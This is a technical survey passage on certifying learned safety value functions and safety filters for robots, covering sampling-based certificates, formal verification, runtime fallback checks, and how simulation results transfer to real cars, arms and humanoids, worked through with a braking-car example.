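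Choosing the largest set that passes makes this likely, because it lowers δ until the share of failing states reaches the tolerance, and those states tend to lie near the edge. With ε = 0.1%, the filter could still be about 5 cm late every time. Lee and colleagues point out that few samples lie near the boundary, where safety is decided. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that conformal sets in general contain a new sample with the promised probability but need not be close in shape to the full reachable set.

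The same mathematics can be applied to complete missions instead of runs of the safety controller from random states. Each mission is simulated with the usual controller and the filter together, from a start the robot will really have. If 2,292 independent missions all succeed, at most 1% of such missions fail. This certifies the combination of controller and filter, not the value function, so a new task or planner requires a new sample. The thousand states along one mission count as only one sample because they are not independent.

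### Sampling around the robot

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) sample closer to where the robot is. They also use the drone race, in which one drone has to overtake another before a gate. Before the race, they simulate pairs of nearby starts to bound how far the trajectories drift apart, and use this bound to construct a cautious certified set. If the drone leaves that set during the race, the program takes a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge, simulates random starts in the ball, and shrinks the ball until no run fails. The learned policy flies the drone inside a certified region, and when the drone is outside one, a planner takes over and tries to bring it back.

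Real-time use limits the sample size. Smith and colleagues drew 158 states at a time, for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, so up to a tenth of a certified region may fail. Even with this sample size, one complete decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step. In 500 simulated races, the combined system succeeded more often than any of the planners and learned policies they compared it with.

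They state clearly that ε bounds failures under the sampling distributions, not under the distribution of states during a race. A smaller ball brings the two distributions closer, but the drone's current state is still a particular point, not a random draw from the ball.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

All these certificates fix the threshold before they rely on it. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let it change while the robot runs. Their *adaptive conformal filtering* builds on a technique for data that arrive one after another, where each item can depend on the earlier ones. It therefore does not need independent samples. At every time step, the filter does the following:

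1. It computes Q, the learned value of the control the robot is about to apply.
2. After the step, it computes R, which is what Q should have been according to the discounted equation with factor γ. The score is Q − R if Q was too high, and zero otherwise.
3. It compares the score with an allowance q, which is a quantile of all earlier scores. A score above q counts as an error.
4. After an error it moves to a higher quantile, which makes q larger. After a step without an error it moves to a slightly lower one.
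5. It lets the task controller act next only if the value of its intended control is at least q + γc + (1−γ) ℓ(x), where c is a small safety threshold. Otherwise the learned safety policy acts.

The designer chooses a target error rate α. With α = 0.2 and the step size of 0.05 from the experiments, the filter raises the quantile by 4 percentage points after an error and lowers it by 1 point after a correct step. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. The theorem guarantees that, for any sequence of states, the share of errors over T steps differs from α by at most a constant divided by T. If the filter starts at its target, this bound is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps.

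In the long run, therefore, the task controller commits a violation, meaning it brings the robot to a state with a learned value below c, on at most a share α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It doesn't limit the number of collisions or rule out a violation at the worst possible moment. Since α is a share of all steps, including those the safety policy controls, up to 2α of the task controller's own steps could be violations if it acts only half the time.

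The guarantee applies to the learned value, not the true one. The score measures whether the network's predictions are consistent from one step to the next, but those predictions can be consistent and still wrong. For example, the function W from the section on training is correct for the braking car up to 8 m/s and 3 m too high at higher speeds. A car approaching at 10 m/s produces no errors, so the filter does not intervene early and brakes 7 m from the wall. The first error appears when the car has slowed to 8 m/s, but by then it is 3.4 m from the wall and needs 6.4 m to stop.

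Huriot and colleagues argue that errors in the learned value during operation can be assumed to go along with changes in true safety, so that the filter becomes more careful when the situation gets more dangerous. This is plausible when the dynamics change, and their first experiment tests such a case. A simulated Dubins car sees its surroundings only as images and has to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers trained the value function with a constant speed and exact steering, and then randomly disturbed one or both. The table compares the adaptive filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1, averaged over 16 runs of about 600 steps:

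| Disturbance | Steps with learned value below 0.1 (fixed / adaptive) | Steps under the safety policy (fixed / adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 22.3 |
| Steering | 4.8 / 1.7 | 18.4 / 25.7 |
| Speed | 3.8 / 2.0 | 13.9 / 22.2 |
| Both | 3.4 / 2.4 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had fewer violations in every case. Violations occurred on at most 0.4% of steps, while the theorem with α = 0.2 only guarantees a limit of about 20%, so the guarantee explains little of this result. The adaptive filter also switched to the safety policy more often, and a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement.

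The second experiment used a harder car simulation, with movable obstacles and runs of 1,000 steps. The learned value was below zero on 140 steps per run with the fixed threshold. With the adaptive threshold, this fell from 54 steps to 20 as α decreased from 0.5 to 0.1. The two filters used the safety policy about equally often, so the adaptive one did better because of when it used the policy. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with the adaptive one.

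## Can a learned safety function be proved correct or checked while the robot runs?

A learned function Vθ can keep a robot safe without equaling V*, as long as its predicted safe set contains no failure states and, from every state in the set, some control keeps the robot inside. Software can prove this for every state in a region, including states that no simulation has visited, but the proofs described below cover systems with at most six state variables. For larger systems, the robot can instead check its fallback controller from its current state while it runs.

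### Two conditions that are enough

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use two conditions. With positive values meaning safe, they are:

1. If Vθ(x) ≥ 0, then ℓ(x) ≥ 0.
2. If Vθ(x) ≥ 0, then some control leads to a next state x′ with Vθ(x′) ≥ 0.

The second condition is called *forward invariance*. Together, the two conditions guarantee safety forever, because a robot that starts in the set is clear of failure and can move to another state in the set, where the same holds. If a disturbance acts on the robot, the next state must be in the set for every disturbance within the limits.

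Here are five functions for the braking car, which can brake at up to 5 m/s² and picks a new control every 0.1 seconds:

| Learned function | Edge of the predicted safe set at 10 m/s | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*/2 | 10 m | holds | holds |
| p − v²/8 | 12.5 m | holds | holds |
| V* + 3, capped at the margin p | 7 m | holds | fails |
| p | 0 m | holds | fails |
| −5 everywhere | none | holds | holds |

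The second function is the value for a car that brakes at only 4 m/s². It is wrong at every positive speed, but the set it describes is safe. For positions up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, this set contains 93% of the true safe set.

The last function passes because its safe set is empty, so there is nothing to check. A proof is therefore of little use unless we also know how large the proven set is.

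The third function gives +1 when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, even though the car can no longer avoid hitting it. Condition 2 holds at this state because full braking leads to another state with value +1. As the car continues to brake, the condition first fails less than half a metre from the wall, with the car still moving at almost 5 m/s. Checking only the states near the predicted edge at 10 m/s would not reveal the mistake.

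### Checking a whole region at once

A verifier covers infinitely many states by computing bounds that hold for every state in a region. For the function p − v²/8, one such region contains all states with positions from 20 to 21 m and speeds from 10 to 10.5 m/s. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the position is at least 18.975 m and the speed is at most 10 m/s. The value is then at least 18.975 − 12.5 = 6.475, so every state in the region satisfies condition 2.

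For positions from 12.5 to 13.5 m, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −1.025, which is inconclusive because it combines the lowest position with the highest speed, a corner of the box outside the predicted safe set. The verifier therefore splits the box and checks the pieces. Splitting works because full braking raises p − v²/8 by about 0.24 m in a step from 10 m/s, which leaves some margin for imprecise bounds. With V*, full braking only holds the value steady, so there is no margin and a box that contains part of the safe set's edge would never pass, however small it is. This is one reason functions that software can verify tend to be cautious.

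Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs either its input or zero. For any fixed pattern of units switched on and off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But their value network has 64 hidden units, so it could have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to check one by one. A solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* instead searches for a counterexample, a state in the predicted safe set whose next state is outside it, and uses bounds to rule out many patterns at a time. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the condition holds at every state.

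### Nine verified networks

Yang and colleagues start with a network trained on the discounted equation with γ = 0.9, whose predicted safe set is usually too large. They search for counterexamples with a fast gradient method and retrain the network on what they find. When the fast search finds none, they call the solver. If the solver finds another counterexample, they retrain again.

They verified a network for each of their nine test systems on an eight-core desktop processor. The last two columns list the final proof and the retraining separately, and the retraining column includes all failed proof attempts.

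| System | State variables | Share of safe states kept | Final proof | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 94% | 0.5 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 3.9 s | 31 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 91% | 11.6 s | 175 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 1.4 s | 185 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | 91% | 2.9 s | 55 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 40% | 171.5 s | 83 s |
| Point mass | 4 | 59% | 48.2 s | 322 s |
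| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 311.9 s | 334 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 5.5 s | 854 s |

"Safe states" here are those from which one fixed controller ran for 100 steps without a failure. Condition 2 requires only that some suitable control exists, but Yang and colleagues check the one this controller chooses, which makes the problem easier for the solver. The shares therefore exclude states that only a better controller could keep safe.

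Two additions to the training made these results possible. The first penalises the network when neighbouring states switch different units on, which leaves fewer on-off patterns. Without any such measure, the planar quadrotor case exceeded the two-hour time limit. The second keeps the safe set from shrinking. Retraining on counterexamples tends to remove good states along with bad ones, and for the robot arm it removed the whole set. Yang and colleagues therefore look for states just outside the set that are clear of failure and enter the set in one step. They then train the network to include those states.

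The proofs apply to the model given to the solver, which has to be piecewise linear. In seven of the nine tasks, the dynamics, the constraints or both are nonlinear, so Yang and colleagues replaced the nonlinear parts with further neural networks and did not bound the approximation error. The proofs cover the original equations only for the double integrator and lane keeping. The systems also have no disturbance. The conditions apply only at the time steps, so the proofs do not rule out a brief collision between steps.

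### Scoring how often the conditions hold

If one cannot prove that the conditions hold, one can still test them at random states. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) does this for value functions from ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step without failure, and the run ends when it fails. With γ = 0.99, a state that is safe forever has a value of 100. A state from which failure is unavoidable within k steps has a value of at most 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), which is about 10 for k = 10.

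Subtracting a threshold that lies between these two numbers from the value function gives a function that is positive for safe states and negative for doomed ones. Tan and colleagues prove that this function is a control barrier function, provided that every doomed state fails within a known number of steps. They use a threshold of 50, and a doomed state's value exceeds it if the robot can delay the failure for 69 steps or more.

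The proof holds even when the learned value has large errors. If doomed states always fail within 10 steps, an error of up to about 45 is acceptable, but if they can last 200 steps, the limit is below 7. The limit applies to the largest error at any state, and nobody knows that error for a trained network.

Tan and colleagues therefore compute two scores. *Validity* is the share of sampled states at which the conditions hold, including a rule that the value may fall by at most 10% per step. *Coverage* is the share of sampled states that the function labels safe. In tests on a cart balancing a pole, a standard network kept the pole up for 493 of 500 steps on average, but its validity was only 48%. Its coverage was 77%. Limiting the network's output to the range of possible values raised validity to 75% and lowered coverage to 48%. The two networks earned nearly the same average reward, so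 reward was a poor guide to whether their values could serve as a safety constraint.

A function with high validity can also be unsafe. On the car's usual test region, the function that is 3 m too high and capped at the margin has a validity of almost 99%, but 5% of the states it labels safe are doomed. With a filter that uses this function, the car crashes every time it drives at the wall at 10 m/s. As with a small average residual, the violations occupy a small region, but every doomed trajectory passes through it.

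### From residuals to error bounds

The largest residual bounds the error, unlike the average. Suppose a learned function never exceeds the margin, and at every state some control keeps it from falling faster than δ per second, whatever the disturbance does. Over T seconds it then falls by at most δT, so if it starts above δT, both it and the margin stay positive. Every state with Vθ > δT is therefore safe for T seconds. The function with the steep ramp at 8 m/s, from the discussion of training, has a residual of up to 8 m/s, so a state needs a value above 16 m to be certified safe for two seconds. This bound is correct but loose, since the real error is only 3 m.

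Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, turn this into a bound in both directions. If the residual is at most ε₂ everywhere and the error at the final time T is at most ε₁, then at time t

Vθ − ε ≤ V* ≤ Vθ + ε, with ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

They prove the bound on the residual with dReal, a solver that handles sines and other nonlinear functions directly, so the network and the dynamics do not need to be piecewise linear. dReal sometimes reports a false counterexample, but if it finds none, the bound holds.

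Their example uses a double integrator, which has two state variables, and a network with only 16 hidden units. They certified ε = 0.30 in 23 minutes. At 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After three minutes of retraining with extra samples near the counterexample, they certified 0.27 in 46 minutes and then 0.243 in 92 minutes. They could not train the network well enough for the next step, 0.219.

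An ε of 0.243 is large for this problem because the value at the final time, x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, is only −0.5 even at the centre of the set. Solanki and colleagues note that dReal limits the size of the network, which makes it hard to reduce ε by using a larger network.

Work from 2026 has extended the theory more than it has increased the size of the systems proved. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) derives error bounds for optimal-control value functions from the residual, and also bounds how far the resulting controller falls short of the best one. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, cover systems with random noise and an opponent, where the value is the probability of ending in a given set. They give a complete proof for a system with one state variable,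 using arithmetic that always rounds bounds in the cautious direction. They also train networks for systems with three, four and ten variables, but do not certify them. They stress that the largest residual in a sample cannot replace a bound that holds everywhere.

### Training for the inequality

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to underestimate V* rather than overestimate it. The network has the form Vθ = ℓ − τ × (a positive number), where τ is the time remaining, so its value can never exceed the margin ℓ. Training penalises states where no control makes the value rise by at least ε per second. An extra term stops the network from labelling every state unsafe, as it did without that term. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem is never above V* and at most ετ below it.

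They tested the method on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 variables. The first two describe one aircraft avoiding another, and a grid solution provides the reference:

| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe (3 / 6 variables) | Safe states labelled unsafe (3 / 6 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% / 1.23% | 0.59% / 0.32% |
| DeepReach with MPC labels and an adversary | 2.66% / 1.96% | 0.21% / 0.40% |
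| ConDR | 0.09% / 0.06% | 0.71% / 0.65% |

The rates in the middle column are shares of the truly unsafe states, and those in the last column are shares of the truly safe ones. ConDR reduces dangerous errors while losing very little of the safe set.

However, it does not provide a proof for the trained network. Across the four systems, the network violated the safety inequality at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for the two versions of DeepReach. In the game with six variables, Givens and colleagues used the learned value as a safety filter and started runs from states that the reference classifies as safe. The aircraft still collided in 2.1% of runs against an opponent that flew straight at it and in 7.8% against a learned opponent. With DeepReach, the collision rates were 3.4% and 9.8%. Some of these collisions may come from the filter rather than the labels, since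 the filter intervenes only when the value reaches zero and then relies on the learned gradient.

### Certifying the surroundings of one state

A proof for the whole safe set has to cover states that the robot may never visit. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify only a small ball of states around a given one, for reach-avoid problems with a bounded disturbance:

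1. They simulate the learned controller from the centre of the ball without a disturbance and record its controls.
2. They compute how far any other trajectory could drift from this one if it starts in the ball, uses the same controls and meets the worst disturbance.
3. They certify the ball if the simulated run reaches the target and keeps clear of failure by more than this drift.

The drift follows from a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much one step can increase the distance between two states. If the states are at most Δ apart now, they are at most LΔ + D apart after the next step, where D is the most the disturbance can add. Similar constants limit how much the margins can change over that distance.

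This bound is simple to compute but grows exponentially with time if L is above 1. For the car with steps of 0.1 seconds, L is about 1.05. Without any disturbance, an initial distance of 0.1 in position and speed combined can grow to at most 0.24 in two seconds, and the bound is 0.27. After ten seconds, the true maximum is 1.0 and the bound is 14.8. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second method, *second-order cone programming*, which describes the possible states more precisely but takes longer.

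Both methods ran about 10 checks per second on a drone race with 12 state variables and a highway scenario with 10. The runs covered 15 and 30 time steps. Li and colleagues then simulated both systems with random disturbances. From starts in the learned reach-avoid set, the controller succeeded in 88.9% of the drone races and 99.2% of the highway runs. From starts in the set certified by the second method, it succeeded every time. Random disturbances are a weak test of a worst-case guarantee, so the proof is better evidence than the simulation results.

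The proof uses the learned controller but not the learned value, so an inaccurate Vθ cannot make it wrong. A poor controller will result in fewer certified states, though. The method also cannot certify states from which the robot would have to react to the disturbance, because the recorded controls are fixed in advance.

The computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but certifying a whole region in advance can take too many checks to be practical. Covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1, and checking them at 10 per second would take over 2,000 years. The method scales to 12 variables because it can certify only the states that matter at the moment.

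### Simulating the fallback before each action

Hsu and colleagues propose a simpler runtime check in their 2021 paper on reach-avoid learning. They treat the learned controller as an *untrusted oracle*, a source of suggestions that the robot tests before relying on them. At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It takes the action that its usual planner intends and simulates the state this would lead to.
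2. From that state, it simulates the learned fallback controller.
3. If the fallback reaches the target without failure, the robot carries out the intended action.
4. Otherwise, it applies the fallback's action.

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the planner's next command is to coast for 0.1 seconds. Coasting would leave the car 11 m from the wall, where full braking would stop it with 1 m to spare, so it may coast. If the car were instead 10.5 m away, coasting would take it to 9.5 m, too close to stop, so it brakes immediately and stops half a metre from the wall.

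If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback succeeds, this remains true after every step, because either the simulation has just confirmed it for the next state or the robot is following a fallback that already succeeded in simulation. There are therefore no false successes. A poor fallback restricts the robot more than necessary but doesn't make it less safe. For example, if the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², the filter takes over about 2.5 m earlier. The false failures in Hsu and colleagues' tests with two Dubins cars, described earlier, are examples of this unnecessary restriction.

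The guarantee requires an exact simulator. The check lets the car continue until it is 10 m from the wall, so if the real brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of the simulated 5 m/s², the car hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. Hsu and colleagues expect small simulator inaccuracies to cause far fewer false successes than the network's own predictions do, but they do not measure this. One remedy is to require the simulated margin to stay larger than the possible drift, which Li and colleagues compute. They suggest using their certificate in such a filter, so that the check covers errors in the measured state and a bounded disturbance, whereas a single simulated run covers only one disturbance.

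The simulation also has to end somewhere safe. In a reach-avoid problem it can stop at the target, and for the braking car it can stop at standstill. If the simulation always stopped after one second, a car at 9 m and 10 m/s would be allowed to coast to 8 m, because one second of braking from there covers only 7.5 m, even though the car could no longer stop in time. For a walking robot, designers first have to find a posture or motion known to be safe indefinitely.

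The computing time grows with the length of the simulated run. Simulating two seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds requires evaluating the controller and the simulator 200 times, one after another. If each step takes 50 microseconds to compute, the check takes 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots. If a detailed physics simulation needs a millisecond per step and the run has 1,000 steps, the check takes one second. A car at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that time, so the simulation would have to start from where the car will be when the check finishes. Hsu and colleagues give no run times.

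### Choosing between the routes

The table compares the methods by what they need and how far the studies took them:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Largest system tested | Safe states given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | the whole predicted set is safe under one controller | exact piecewise-linear model, no disturbance | 6 variables | 4% to 60% of those the controller keeps safe |
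| Solanki and colleagues | the value is within ε of V* | exact formula for the dynamics, bounded disturbance | 2 variables | those with a learned value below ε |
| Givens and colleagues | nothing for the trained network | formula for the dynamics, bounded disturbance | 13 variables | under 1%, judged by a grid on the two smallest systems |
| Li and colleagues | a ball of states reaches the target safely | known Lipschitz constants, bounded disturbance | 12 variables | more for long runs and large disturbances |
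| Hsu and colleagues | the fallback succeeds from the next state | exact simulator at runtime | 3 variables | 2.5% and 4.8% false failures |

Proofs that cover a whole set of states can handle about as many variables as a grid solver. Within that range, they have the advantage of covering the states between grid points, and they may also be faster. Retraining and proof for the six-variable robot arm took about 14 minutes, whereas the coarse six-dimensional grid of Bui and colleagues took about 24 hours. These times are not directly comparable, because the two problems differ and the arm's proof covered only 40% of the states that its controller could handle.

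For a quadrotor with 13 variables, the practical choice is between a runtime check and a statistical certificate from simulations. The runtime check protects better when the simulator is accurate and fast, because it tests the state the robot is about to enter. The accuracy of Vθ then affects safety much less, since the robot no longer relies on the sign of Vθ. The quality of the learned fallback matters more, because it determines how often the check interrupts the robot's task.

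## What does agreement in simulation say about a physical robot?

A grid solution, a learned value function and a set of rollouts usually use the same mathematical model of a robot. If they agree, the computations are probably right for that model, but the real robot may brake less well, react later or be wider than the model assumes. Tests on physical robots can reveal such errors, but the tests described below are so small that they can rule out only high failure rates.

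### Three matching answers from one wrong model

Suppose engineers model the braking car with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², but worn tyres limit the real car to 4 m/s². At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the formula gives a value of +2, and a fine grid and a well-trained network give almost the same value. The simulated car stops 2 m short of the wall. The real car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

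More simulations would not reveal the problem. For positions up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, the real car crashes from 7% of the states that all three methods label safe. In the simulator, every run from the states labeled safe succeeds, so 2,292 runs would certify a failure rate of at most 1%, which is correct for the simulated car but not for the real one. One hard stop on a test track would expose the error, because the real car would take 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m.

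The three methods usually share a margin function as well. Suppose the car's distance sensor sits half a metre behind the front bumper, and the program uses its reading as the distance to the wall. At a reading of 10.3 m and a speed of 10 m/s, all three methods give a value of +0.3. But the bumper is only 9.8 m from the wall, so the car hits it at 1.4 m/s even with perfect brakes.

Scoring simulated runs by something other than the margin can catch this kind of mistake. *CrossSafe*, which trains a safety filter for two-armed robots, computes the margin from spheres around the robot and a box around the obstacle, but counts a collision only when the physics simulator detects contact. Errors in the dynamics are harder to catch this way, because the same simulator is usually used for both training data and tests.

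### Disturbance bounds as an allowance for model error

Engineers can allow for an inaccurate model with a disturbance bound like the one for the slippery road, here a limit on how far braking may fall short of 5 m/s². The table shows what happens from 10 m/s if the filter takes over at the edge of the resulting safe set and brakes fully until the car stops or hits the wall:

| Assumed shortfall in braking | Filter brakes from | Real braking 4.5 m/s² | Real braking 4 m/s² | Real braking 3.5 m/s² |
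|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 m | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 4.5 m/s | hits at 5.5 m/s |
| up to 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | stops 1.4 m short | stops at the wall | hits at 3.5 m/s |
| up to 2 m/s² | 16.7 m | stops 5.6 m short | stops 4.2 m short | stops 2.4 m short |

The guarantee holds only if the real shortfall stays within the bound. If the bound is 1 m/s² and the real shortfall is 1.1 m/s², the car hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. A larger bound prevents this but makes the filter brake earlier on every approach, even when the brakes work perfectly.

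Measurements can help in choosing the bound, but a few are not enough to establish the worst case. Suppose the weakest of ten test stops reaches 4.1 m/s². Even if conditions stay the same, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of being weaker than all ten.

The disturbance must also describe the right kind of error. A bound on braking does not account for a delay between the filter's decision and the brakes. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.05 seconds adds half a metre to the stopping distance. With a bound of 1 m/s² and real braking of 4.5 m/s², the car has a margin of 1.4 m and still stops in time. If real braking is 4 m/s², it has no margin and crashes.

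*A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) replaces the disturbance with a range of possible values for an uncertain quantity, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. At each step, the program simulates the learned safety controller with many masses from the range and uses the smallest margin as the safety value. It then narrows the range using the observed motion. Shih, Meier and Rai prove that this value never exceeds the true safety value if the range is a finite list that contains the true mass. With a continuous range, the program can only try a sample of masses, and the guarantee no longer holds.

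Each setting had 200 simulated runs, all starting close to danger. With the method, a two-link arm avoided the obstacle in 99.5% of runs, compared with 85% when the program trusted a single wrong mass. For a three-link arm, the program also had the wrong joint damping and never corrected it. The success rate still rose from 64.5% to 87%, so allowing for one error can partly compensate for another. Although a cautious value can trigger the safety controller earlier, it does not improve the controller itself. For a three-link arm without damping, the method succeeded in only 39.5% of runs, compared with 27.5% for the single mass.

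### A race car in simulation and on a real track

Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a safety value for a small race car on 20 simulated tracks. The network receives a 128 × 128 pixel image of the track from above, along with the car's speed, rotation, steering and sideways slip. It also receives a disturbance scale between 0 and 0.3, which lets the operator choose how much model error to allow for. The disturbance pushes the car sideways and weakens its steering and acceleration. At a scale of 0.1 and a speed of 9 m/s, the push can reach 1 m/s.

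The filter uses a control barrier function to choose among many sampled controls, and if none is acceptable, the learned safety controller takes over. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each, at a disturbance scale of 0.1, the filtered car never collided and averaged more than 9 m/s. Without the filter, the planner collided in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on three unfamiliar ones. The researchers deliberately chose a poorly tuned planner, so the filter had many mistakes to correct. Even if all 50 trials are treated as one sample, zero collisions only show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 5.8%.

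Before the physical test, Feng and colleagues trained the networks further on 20 smaller simulated tracks, so the real car used a different network from the one in the 50 trials. A laptop ran the filter and sent commands to a radio-controlled car by Wi-Fi, with a total delay of about 50 milliseconds. The commands specified speed and turning rate, but the network had learned to choose acceleration and steering rate. To allow for these differences, they set the disturbance scale to 0.2. With the filter, the car completed 10 laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without the filter, it collided three times in its first lap.

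Ten filtered laps are enough to suggest that the filter helped. If it made no difference and collisions were independent, the chance of all three collisions falling in the one unfiltered lap out of eleven would be about 1 in 1,300. But the unfiltered car followed the racing line at maximum speed, while the filtered one averaged 1.07 m/s, so a simple speed limit might have prevented some of the collisions.

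The laps are much weaker evidence of how often the filter fails. If each lap were an independent trial, ten successes would bound the failure rate at 26% with 95% confidence. At the stricter confidence level from the earlier certificates, β = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound would be 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of laps fail would take 299 laps without a collision. Ten laps by the same car on the same track are also not fully independent, and they do not cover other tracks.

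The physical test also left out two likely sources of error. It hardly tested the car's perception, because a motion-capture system supplied the car's position after localisation with its own laser scanner proved unreliable at higher speeds. Feng and colleagues also set their simulator to ignore tyre slip below 1.5 m/s, the physical car's top speed. The laps therefore tested the simpler part of the model and not the tyre-slip part, which matters at 9 m/s, where the stopping distance is 36 times as long for the same braking.

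### Safety values computed from images

A robot without motion capture has to judge safety from its cameras and other sensors. Many recent methods first compress each observation into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*. A *world model* consists of the network that does this compression and another that predicts the next latent state for a given action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gets the margin from a classifier trained on examples of safe and failed states, then solves the discounted safety equation entirely on motion that the world model predicts.

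One test of the method used a simulated Dubins car that has to avoid a round obstacle. The world model learned from images and the car's heading, recorded over 2,000 random drives. For comparison, a grid solver used the car's true position, equations and margin. Because the solver and the learned method do not share a model, the comparison can reveal errors in the learned dynamics and margin, and in that respect it is more informative than most.

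Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for the learned safety monitor. The F1 score is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of correctly identified states of one class and e is the number of errors of both kinds. A score of 0.984 means about three errors for every 100 correctly identified states, but it does not show how many of these errors are dangerous. A simple rule that flags only the obstacle itself, ignoring the car's future motion, would already score about 0.83 if the chosen class is the unsafe states, or 0.95 if it is the safe ones. (These two figures follow from the car's turning circle and a test area of 2 × 2 m.)

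The method can also handle failures that are hard to express as a formula. On a real robot arm, it kept human operators from spilling sweets while they lifted an open bag, but the paper describes these results as qualitative. It also notes that even if the program solved the equation perfectly, any assurance would hold only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

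A latent state may lack information that safety depends on. A single photograph can show that the braking car is 9 m from the wall, but not whether it is moving at 5 m/s, which lets it stop easily, or at 10 m/s, which is too fast to stop in time. A network given only the photograph has to assign both states the same value, so it must either reject the safe state or accept the unsafe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how cautious a filter has to be when its latent state lacks such information.

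The world model's predictions can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a world model may predict harmless outcomes for dangerous actions, which makes the safety value too high and delays the filter. In the proposed remedy, the program compares each predicted latent state with the one it later observes, uses past errors to set a range around each new prediction, and takes the lowest safety value in that range. This range resembles a disturbance bound that adjusts itself while the robot runs.

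### Unfamiliar robots and written rules

Two studies from 2026 test whether one image-based filter can serve several robots or several safety rules. *CrossSafe* trains a filter on four two-armed robots and tests it on those four and on a fifth. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one that reads a rule such as "avoid the milk box". Both studies ran only in simulation and used planners that ignored the obstacle. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

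| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robots used in training | 64.1% | 39.8% |
| Two-armed robot not used in training | 64.1% | 49.8% |
| Grabbing under a written rule, true object positions | 76% | 46% |
| Grabbing under a written rule, images | 76% | 46% |
| Wiping under a written rule, true object positions | 84% | 48% |
| Wiping under a written rule, images | 84% | 72% |

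The figures for the two-armed robots are averages over five robots, each left out of training once. When one of them, the Piper, was left out, the filter raised the robot's collision rate from 51.6% to 56%.

Discounting may explain some of the remaining collisions of the two-armed robots. Their filter uses γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second, an average look-ahead of only 0.4 seconds, and intervenes only when the value falls below zero. A discount this strong makes many doomed states look safe, as the braking car example showed.

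Running the written-rule filter with true object positions helps separate perception errors from other errors. In the grabbing task, the collision rate was 46% with true positions and with images, so poor vision does not explain most of these collisions. In the wiping task, the rate was 48% with true positions and 72% with images, so perception probably matters more there. Each collision rate comes from 50 runs and is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points in either direction. With the image-based filter, the robot also wiped away only 6% of the dirt, compared with 62% without a filter.

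Tabbara and colleagues then replaced the objects with ones that were not in the filter's training data. In runs where the planner steered towards the forbidden object, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52% for grabbing and from 38% to 56% for wiping.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether a general vision-language model could supply the margin by judging from an image whether the robot had broken the rule. The best of the eleven models recognised 56.4% of failures and 95.2% of non-failures. A margin based on it would wrongly be positive in the other 44% of failures, and any reference solution or rollout scored with the same margin would contain the same errors. The team therefore used the true distances as the margin, even when they trained the filter on images.

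### Humanoids in simulation and in the laboratory

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, filters the walking commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation. The simulator reproduces a real laboratory from video recordings, with up to two bins near the robot's path. The robot collided in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a camera-based filter, 20% with a laser scanner and 18% with both. The thesis defines success as reaching the goal without a collision, so the success and collision rates should total at most 100%. Without a filter they total 104%, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

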